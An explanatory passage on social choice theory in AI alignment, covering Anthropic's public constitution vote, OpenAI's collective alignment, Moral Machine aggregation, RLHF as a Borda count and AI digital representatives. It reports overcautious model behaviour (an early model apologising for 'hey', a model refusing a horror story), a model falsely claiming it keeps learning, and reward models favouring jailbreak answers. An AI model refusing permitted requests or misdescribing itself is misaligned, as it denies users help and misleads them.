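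Some of the rejected statements were real opinions about how an AI system should behave. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was true in 2023, but a vote would have shown whether people wanted this behaviour if it became possible.

### How group-aware consensus selected the statements

To choose among the remaining 275 statements, the researchers first divided the voters into clusters. Polis places each voter on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It then applies k-means clustering, which sorts points into a given number of clusters by how close they are to each cluster's centre. This produced two clusters, with 708 and 386 members (about 65% and 35%) before the researchers removed invalid participants.

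The group-aware consensus score for a statement *s* is the product of its rates of agreement across the clusters:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

*G* is the set of clusters, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of cluster *g* agrees with the statement. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, gives the usual estimate on its page *Group Informed Consensus*. It is the number of agreements plus one, divided by the number of votes plus two, so a statement with no votes starts at one half. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement.

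Multiplying the rates lets one united cluster keep a statement's score low, however much everyone else likes it. If 95% of one cluster and 10% of another agree, the score is 0.095. Each cluster also counts equally, whatever its size, so with clusters of 708 and 386, a member of the smaller one has nearly twice as much influence on the score as a member of the larger.

The standard Polis software always looks for between two and five clusters, and Gelauff found that three quarters of the conversations with a reported number of clusters had exactly two. The software would probably split a public with no real division into two clusters as well, so finding two doesn't show that the American public holds two kinds of opinion about chatbots.

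The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70 and no natural cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took public statements in descending order of score until those also contained 95 ideas. The last statement included had a score of 0.723, above the median, so fewer than half of the 275 statements got in. A statement equally popular in both clusters needed about 85% agreement in each, and no statement could get in with less than 72.3% in either.

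The researchers kept their existing training method, which they thought was more likely to work if the new constitution resembled the old one. They also wanted a fair comparison between the two models. These are good reasons for a first experiment, but they meant that the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 50 ideas, the same votes would have produced a much shorter public constitution with a higher threshold for inclusion.

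Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off. They mention matching the number of principles, 58, instead. Another option was to keep every statement and use the higher-scoring ones more often in training, which would have avoided a cut-off.

Some of the last statements selected probably got in by chance. Surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller cluster. If 85% of 50 people agree with a statement, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

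### How votes on other statements can change the winner

Suppose two clusters contain 65% and 35% of the voters. Statement A has 90% agreement in the larger cluster and 50% in the smaller, while statement B has 68% in both.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | All voters | Score with two clusters | Score if the larger cluster splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 50% | 76% | 0.450 | 0.405 |
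| Statement B | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0.462 | 0.314 |

B narrowly wins, although A has more support overall. The score should work this way if the aim is to protect the smaller cluster, only half of which agrees with A.

The software might instead split the larger cluster in half because its members disagree about something else, such as whether a chatbot should have emotions. Both halves still support A and B at the same rates as before. A's score becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.405, and B's becomes 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.314. A now wins, although nobody has changed their vote on either statement, because the larger camp contains two clusters and its opinion counts twice.

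Neither statement would have reached the cut-off of 0.723, but the same reversal can happen among more popular ones. With two clusters, a statement with 98% agreement in the larger and 73% in the smaller scores 0.715 and misses the cut-off, while one with 86% in both scores 0.740 and passes. If the larger cluster splits into halves with the same agreement rates, the first statement scores higher, 0.701 to 0.636.

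The number of clusters depends on how the software calculates it. Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result can depend on the order of events as well as on the final votes. Gelauff recalculated the number of clusters from the final votes alone and got a different answer in 42 of 112 conversations, with a higher number in 33 of them. Neither answer is necessarily more correct. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* states that there is no one "right way" to detect groups and warns that the consensus score can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

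This doesn't show that Anthropic's two clusters were a poor choice. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check how the constitution would change with three or four clusters. One possible fix is to rank statements by their lowest agreement in any cluster. B would then win by 68% to 50% both before and after the split, but other changes to the clusters could still change the result. The proportional veto core avoids the problem because it needs no clusters.

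### Why Arrow's theorem does not force this result

The example closely resembles a failure of Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the order of A and B depends on votes about other statements, which determine the clusters. A moderator might also change which of A and B wins by rejecting a third statement, since Polis excludes votes on rejected statements when it forms clusters.

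Arrow's theorem does not directly apply, because it concerns rules that accept every possible ranking. An agree/disagree ballot only sorts statements into two levels, so someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* cannot express both preferences on it. The theorem's proof depends on voters with rankings like this.

With two-level ballots, ranking statements by how many people agree with them meets all of Arrow's other conditions, as long as everybody votes on every statement. The totals cannot form a cycle, no voter is a dictator, and if everyone agrees with *x* and disagrees with *y*, *x* finishes higher. The rule also satisfies independence, because people who agree with both statements, or with neither, add equally to the two totals. The gap between the totals therefore depends only on the people who agree with just one.

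The designers could have satisfied independence by counting agreements. They gave it up to protect smaller clusters, which is defensible, but the theorem did not require them to. The Habermas Machine counts full rankings, so its designers had no such easy option.

If a pass counted as a middle level between agreeing and disagreeing, voters could express any ranking of three statements, and the theorem would apply to rules that used those rankings. Group-aware consensus avoids this by scoring a pass the same as a disagreement.

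Simple ballots avoid the theorem by leaving out information, but their results can then depend on when voters choose to say "agree". In the earlier seven-voter election, suppose everyone agrees only with their first choice. Option *a* gets four agreements, *b* two and *c* one. If everyone also agrees with their second choice, *b* wins with seven, against four for *a* and three for *c*. The winner changes because the voters use a looser standard for agreeing, although their preferences stay the same. Participants in the experiment also couldn't indicate which of the many rules they supported mattered most.

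There are other ways to count these votes. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work by Halpern and colleagues that treats such votes as incomplete approval ballots in a committee election. Here the committee would be the constitution and its members the statements. A proportional method might give a third of the voters about a third of the rules. That is attractive for a report on public opinion, but it could give a chatbot contradictory instructions, so broad agreement seems a better aim for a constitution.

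Some evidence favours methods from social choice theory for summarising opinion. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from such a method than by one from Polis.

### From popular statements to training rules

Three people independently merged similar statements among those selected and settled their disagreements by consensus. For example, they reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four. The final constitution had 75 principles.

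Merging duplicate statements reduces an idea's influence, because the grader uses principles to compare responses and a repeated idea comes up more often. Anthropic is not sure it was right to merge them, since keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. But Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so several people may submit the same idea without knowing it is already there, which makes repetition a poor measure of support. Anthropic's own constitution does repeat ideas, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

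Rewording also changed the meaning a little. The prohibition "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" became an instruction to choose the response that *least* endorses them, and that response might still break the original rule. Anthropic considered leaving each statement unchanged and asking the grader which response was more consistent with it. This would have required less editing but departed from a style that had already worked.

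People voted on each statement separately, which can lead a group to contradict itself, as in the discursive dilemma. The high cut-off makes a direct contradiction unlikely, because every selected statement had an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in both clusters. If three claims cannot all be true, a consistent person agrees with at most two of them, so average agreement with the three cannot exceed two thirds.

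Principles that are consistent in general can still conflict in a particular case. One public principle favours the response most likely to go along with a user's questions "without filter", while another rules out advice on unlawful acts. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the model has a reason to follow each. Huang and colleagues set no priorities among the principles and left such trade-offs to the model. The votes could not have settled them either, because nobody had voted on which principle should take priority.

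Staff also had to adjust the training. According to Anthropic, early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for having been inappropriate and harmful. The team reduced the weight of the harmlessness training data until people who tested the model found the balance acceptable. The public had no part in this adjustment, which had a large effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic also thinks using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because few of the prompts may have been relevant to some of the public principles.

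### How the public's model behaved

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. It also tended to encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues named the models Public and Standard, after their constitutions. The two models scored about the same on most tests. The last two rows below show Elo scores, which are based on how often human raters preferred each model in conversation. Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, has a score of zero.

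| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The harmlessness result is uncertain. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just significant, and they label it "harmfulness" in their table but interpret it as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic reports no significant difference.

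The clearest change was in social bias. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The reduction was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

On a test based on opinion surveys, the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The model declined to give political opinions more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. A model can therefore resemble people less even when it follows their wishes about its conduct.

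The researchers also wrote prompts they expected to bring out differences between the models. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, the Public model explained why it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, apparently because of a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". Probably few of the people who agreed that an AI system should not be scary wanted it to refuse horror stories. Huang and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

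Another principle, which called for responses that show learning and improvement, may have made the Public model less truthful. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The Standard model replied that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The public constitution also contains several principles about honesty, but they did not prevent the Public model's answer.

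These are selected examples, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. The experiment shows that changing the list of principles can change a model's behaviour, but not that the new behaviour is what the voters wanted.

Huang and colleagues are more confident about the level of agreement. For a typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points, and they suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a high level of agreement is normal on Polis. Across the conversations that Gelauff studied, about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. The software also favors popular statements. Under the standard settings of the time, a statement with ten agreements had up to 121 times the priority of an equally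 distinctive one with ten disagreements, so participants could soon stop seeing an unpopular idea.

People can also easily agree that an AI system should be kind or honest. The researchers labelled eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, including one on free speech and one on marginalised communities. None of the eight clearly appears in the constitution, although one public principle discourages conspiracy theories. Two of them, which ranked individual liberty and the common good in opposite orders, were left out because the clusters disagreed about them. The constitution therefore contains what most participants could accept, without the questions that divided them. Huang and colleagues avoid strong claims that it represents the will of the American public.

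### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI introduced a major update to it in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). OpenAI also said at the time that it wanted much broader public input in future and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a fuller exercise that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI collected these comparisons to revise a document rather than to train a model directly, as companies often do.

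OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model read the Model Spec, which leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings.

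The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read participants' answers and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model wrote the proposals and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every answer from a much larger group.

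OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. A review was sensible because people who judge one response at a time may not consider whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. But the participants never voted on the final proposals, so OpenAI had no direct check on whether it had understood their views.

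OpenAI's process gave the public less control than Anthropic's experiment had. Anthropic's researchers chose the formula and the cut-off, but after that the votes determined which statements got in, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. OpenAI published its data too, but no formula determined which proposals passed. The company also made changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec less likely. But OpenAI was revising the document that it actually uses, and its participants judged specific responses, which avoids some of the vagueness of rules such as "be kind". OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

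Anthropic took a different approach to its next major constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it published in January 2026. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote first drafts of some passages.

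Many other employees gave feedback, including three of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin. The document also names 16 outside commenters, including a Catholic bishop. According to The Decoder, Anthropic consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The acknowledgements do not mention a public vote.

The new constitution would also be much harder to put to a vote on Polis. The 2023 version was a list of short principles that people could accept or reject one at a time. The 2026 document runs to 84 pages and mostly explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations, because Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. It gives guidance on the conflicts between principles that the public constitution left to the model, but that guidance comes from Anthropic. The company expects to keep seeking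 feedback from outside experts on future versions, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*.

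## Training one model on many people's judgements

The public constitution experiment left a record of votes that anyone can recount. Other systems combine people's views during training, without an election that outsiders could inspect. Developers ask many people to compare pairs of options, fit a model to their answers, and use the model to judge new cases. The fitting procedure acts as an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

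### The Moral Machine election

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. A session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing some pedestrians. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could settle such dilemmas in a split second.

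The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, which recorded who would die and whether any pedestrians were crossing legally. For each respondent, they estimated 23 weights that showed how much each feature mattered to that person. The person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise, since people do not always answer consistently. The researchers then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights. In a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

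Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their statistical model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up on somebody's ballot. These rules include plurality, the Borda count, and the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat head to head.

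In the proof, the averaged model generates each ballot by adding random noise to the same set of scores. If *a* has a higher score than *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A voting rule that treats the options alike therefore has no basis for choosing *b* over *a*.

Real voters need not divide so neatly. In the seven-voter election, four people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and nobody ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, which favours *a*. But two people rank them *b*, *c*, *a* and nobody ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*, which favours *b*. No single set of scores with this kind of noise could produce those ballots, and the voting rules give different results for them. The theorem applies only after averaging has replaced disagreement between people with random variation around one opinion, and that averaging already determines the collective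 choice. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theorem to other definitions of a dominant option, including one based on majority preference.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked how much the averaging lost by comparing the averaged model's choices in 3,000 test cases with the options that won a Borda count of the respondents' separate models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the averaged model rarely went against the majority.

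This is reassuring about the averaging, but the test compares models with other models. Respondents answered about 14 questions each, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In the researchers' simulations with 20 features, even 30 answers per person led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time. The researchers expect many of the errors to cancel out across so many people. They also concede that letting a victim's gender or profession count at all is contentious, and the respondents had no vote on the list of features.

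The averaging also gives more consistent people more influence. The model assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's judgements, so it can represent a very consistent person only by giving them larger weights, which pull the average further.

### When averaging erases a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) tested the averaging method on an imaginary population made up of a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and both groups' weights have the same overall size. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. The table applies the paper's formula to a minority of 30%.

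| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

Averaging the weights amounts to adding up everyone's strength of preference. A 30% minority therefore wins a dispute only if its members feel more than 7/3 times as strongly as the majority's members. When the two groups have nearly opposite preferences, they feel about equally strongly about almost everything, so the minority almost always loses.

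This is the usual result of adding up welfare on a common scale, and it treats the minority better than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, which would give them nothing. The complaint is convincing only if a group with 30% of the people should win about 30% of the disputes. But the example shows that the choice of rule matters when people really disagree, since averaging and majority voting give different answers in 26% of the disputes in the first row.

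The minority's position gets worse if people misreport their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. With a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if the angle is below about 155°. Visitors to a website probably would not bother to misreport, but organised groups might if real decisions depended on the answers.

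One obvious fix is to use the median of each weight, which removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then always wins. Another is to use the weights of one person picked at random. This also removes the incentive and gives a 30% minority 30% of the decisions on average, but it leaves life-and-death decisions to chance. Feffer (2023), in a summary also called *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, questions the dilemmas themselves, since a real car might be able to warn the pedestrians or use an emergency brake.

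The percentages in the table are illustrations, not estimates, because real opinion does not split into two uniform groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) provides some evidence from the Moral Machine data that a single combined model is biased towards majority opinion. In the paper's tests, such a model performed much like a rule that picks the most popular option each time.

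### One score for everybody

Chatbot developers usually train one model on everyone's judgements instead of modelling each person separately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers use these choices, but not the annotators' identities, to train a reward model that gives the preferred responses higher scores. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

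The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*x*) is the score of response *x*, the model predicts how often people will choose *x* over *y*:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

Developers pick the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank the responses by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and freedom to give each response any score.

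The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all pairs come up equally often, a response with more wins must have a higher score. The scores then rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, which also measures total wins.

Suppose the seven voters are annotators, the options *a*, *b* and *c* are responses, and each annotator compares every pair once. Then *b* wins nine comparisons, *a* wins eight and *c* wins four. The best-fitting scores are about 1.02 for *b*, 0.82 for *a* and 0 for *c*.

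| Pair | Actual choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 57% choose *a* | 45% choose *a* |
| *a* and *c* | 57% choose *a* | 69% choose *a* |
| *b* and *c* | 86% choose *b* | 74% choose *b* |

Training therefore steers the chatbot towards *b*, although four of the seven annotators rank *a* first. The scores also wrongly predict that most people will choose *b* over *a*.

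The order can also depend on how often annotators see each pair. If they see *b* against *c* less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, *a* gets the highest score, because *b*'s big win over *c* counts for less, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Manipulating an ordinary Borda ballot requires changing the list of options or the votes, but here it is enough to change how often each pair is shown, which could easily happen by accident. Annotators can also gain by lying, as voters can under the Borda count.

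Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a different problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. In their example, 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The other 20% badly need the information. Pooled comparisons show only that most users prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. More data of the same kind would not help. The researchers proved that no fixed method that sees only such anonymous comparisons can always rank responses by their average value to users.

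They also describe when pooling works well. If people's disagreements are spread in the same way over every response, the scores rank responses by average value. Giving less weight to extreme preferences is also sometimes an advantage, because the people with the strongest feelings may want something dangerous.

One partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they judged each response by the low end of its predicted range, the figure fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at recognising helpful responses fell slightly, from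 68.2% to 66.2%. The low end works somewhat like a veto, because a response scores badly if part of the data counts strongly against it.

### What the impossibility results prove about training

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating the annotators as voters and the chatbot's outputs as options. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule exists for aligning an AI system democratically. That is correct, but the theorem does not imply that RLHF has a dictator. Pooled training is a Borda count, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives rather than non-dictatorship.

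Mishra also uses a theorem about personal freedom that Sen proved in 1970. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If Prude may choose between reading it and leaving it unread, Prude leaves it unread. If Lewd may make the same choice, Lewd reads it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so each outcome loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over a private matter.

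Mishra argues from this that RLHF cannot align one model with everybody's private values, and recommends building models for particular groups of users. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem is less of an obstacle for a chatbot than for Prude and Lewd. They must settle on one outcome, whereas a chatbot can give different users different answers, although the conflict returns when people object to what it tells somebody else.

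Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models more like those that developers use. Such a model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from the responses' features. In their version, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which means that some rankings are impossible to produce. They checked two conditions:

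- Pareto optimality: if every annotator ranks one response above another, so does the reward model.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model produces that ranking.

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" (Ge et al., 2024) proves that the Bradley–Terry model and a wide class of similar methods fail two conditions. The first is unanimity, which requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the learned reward function scores it higher. The second requires that if some available reward function would order every pair of responses as the majority does, the method produces that ordering. Both failures occur even when every annotator ranks all the responses and all pairs count equally. The failure of unanimity is more surprising, because every standard voting rule, including the Borda count, satisfies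 it.

Their proof can be illustrated with two features of a response, detail and warmth. The majority likes both but cares much more about warmth. The minority dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Suppose there are three quite different responses with the following features:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |

In every pair, the majority chooses the more detailed response, so detail alone best explains the pooled choices and warmth gets a weight of zero. We then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of *c* has very slightly less detail and slightly more warmth. Everybody prefers this copy to *c*, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the fitted model still gives detail a positive weight and warmth almost none, so it ranks *c* higher. This mistake barely reduces the model's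 accuracy because the two scores are so close.

A real reward model can learn new features during training, so it may avoid some of these failures. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to show that their method outperforms existing ones.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much welfare is lost by learning only from comparisons. They measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose more reliably between two responses when the gap in utility is larger. A number β measures this reliability. At β = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0 about 99% of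 the time, but picks one worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

Because users' choices vary with the size of the gap in utility, the pooled data contain some information about strength of preference, but not enough to reliably identify the response with the highest average utility. Suppose 20% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for any other response. But at β = 5, every pair of responses splits the users almost exactly in half, so the comparisons barely distinguish the minority's favourite from the rest.

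Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below the following limit when there are many possible responses:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5 the limit is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average. For the Borda count, and therefore for RLHF without further restrictions, the paper proves only that the distortion is at most the square of this number, which guarantees about 16%.

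In practice, developers also keep a chatbot from drifting too far from the original model. With this restriction, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In the researchers' example, most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives. The fitted scores are accurate for that response but wrong for the two responses the chatbot mainly chooses between. If the pairs are sampled in certain uneven ways, the distortion has no limit. Uneven sampling also matters for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that uses the same kind of scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

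These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when annotators compare responses the original model normally gives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a response to their work whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) see social choice theory as a source of methods as well as obstacles. They point out that the theory has expanded since Arrow's time to cover approvals, grades, probabilities and judgements about whether claims are true. Developers who know this work could choose what to ask people and how to combine the answers, instead of using their statistical software's default rule. In the college example, the low-income students could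 grade information about grants as essential, although somebody would still have to decide how to compare such grades across people.

Several researchers have proposed replacements for the hidden Borda count. Ge and colleagues adapted the Copeland rule to reward models based on features. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it chooses from the responses that the features allow there, picking the one with the most head-to-head wins. It never overrides a unanimous preference, so it meets both of their conditions. It requires only the majority preference for each pair of responses and any unanimous preferences, so developers could estimate these from a sample. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another practical algorithm, which broke the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry model on artificial and real data.

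Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a search for a mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture the chatbot could use. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses the method's link to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee under their assumptions, however the developers choose the pairs to compare. In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, the method gives each response a third of the time.

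For the seven annotators, both the Copeland rule and Nash learning choose *a*, the Condorcet winner, whereas pooled scores choose *b*. This is an improvement only for someone who thinks a majority should prevail. Neither method helps the low-income students, because both follow the majority when there are only two responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares AI models by their impact instead of their internal parameters, which makes it easier for developers to build in a social goal other than the highest total welfare.

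Mishra proposes that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to the public. For a model trained on pooled comparisons, an auditor would need to know not only that the rule is the Borda count but also how often annotators saw each pair, because that frequency alone can determine whether *a* or *b* wins.

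## Digital representatives that speak and vote for citizens

Pooled training turns many people's judgements into a single model, while a rival proposal gives each citizen a digital representative, an AI agent that states opinions or votes on their behalf. The researcher César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018 under the name augmented democracy, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) sets out the case for it. Few people have time to study every proposal before a parliament, so parties offer bundles of proposals and voters choose a bundle. Someone who likes one party's tax policy and another's health policy has to give up one of them. An agent that had unlimited time and accurately represented this person's views could vote on each proposal separately, which would let everybody take part in every decision. This is different from electing a machine, which voters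 have shown little wish to do. An "AI mayor" candidate in the Japanese city of Tama won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

Each agent must represent its owner accurately, and some rule must then combine what all the agents say. Perfect agents would solve only the first problem. If the seven voters from the earlier election each sent a perfect agent, the agents would submit the same ballots as their owners, so *a* would still win under plurality rule and *b* under the Borda count. Perfect agents for three voters in a Condorcet cycle would reproduce the cycle. An owner can find an agent's mistake by reading its ballot, but reading all seven ballots does not show whether *a* or *b* ought to win.

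### What makes an agent a good representative

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the first problem. The team, at Google DeepMind, includes several developers of the Habermas Machine. Jarrett and colleagues consider it too strict to require that an agent be a clone, as likely as its owner to say any given thing in any given situation, because differences in wording may not affect the decision. This standard can also be too lax, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion.

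They judge agents by results instead. In their terms, a mechanism is whatever turns the participants' words and votes into an outcome, such as a voting rule or the Habermas Machine's whole procedure. Agents are good representatives if the mechanism produces the same expected payoffs with them as with the people they stand for. The researchers measure the largest gap:

$$\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T},\; Q \in \mathcal{Q}} L\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega) \mid \text{people}, \tau\big],\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega) \mid \text{agents}, \tau\big]\Big)$$

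Here *τ* is a mechanism, *ω* is the outcome, *Q* scores the outcome for each participant, and *L* measures the gap between the two sets of scores. A gap of zero means perfect representation. The evaluator chooses 𝒯 and 𝒬, the sets of mechanisms and scorings to consider.

Fidelity therefore depends on which mechanisms are in the set. Suppose two of the four agents for *a*'s supporters report the ranking *a*, *c*, *b* instead of *a*, *b*, *c*. If the set contains only plurality rule, they are perfect representatives, because only first places count. Adding the Borda count to the set makes them poor representatives, because under that rule their reports change the winner from *b* to *a*. Their owners prefer this result, but the definition requires the same payoffs, not better ones. A city that changed its voting rule would have to test its citizens' agents again.

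Under a dictatorship, an agent that said nothing would perfectly represent everybody except the dictator. A good score for the agents is therefore no evidence that the rule gives people any influence.

For their experiment, the researchers used records of 1,662 sessions of the Habermas Machine, with 2,290 British participants. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on the critiques people had written of draft group statements. These models served as agents that replaced people only in writing critiques. An agent received the question, a person's original opinion and the draft, and wrote a critique in that person's place. The mediator then revised the draft as usual. The test used people and questions absent from the training data.

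One participant, for example, supported a tax on the wealthy but feared that a severe one would drive them abroad. The larger trained agent agreed with the draft and added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave. The smaller one wrote only that the draft captured the nuances well.

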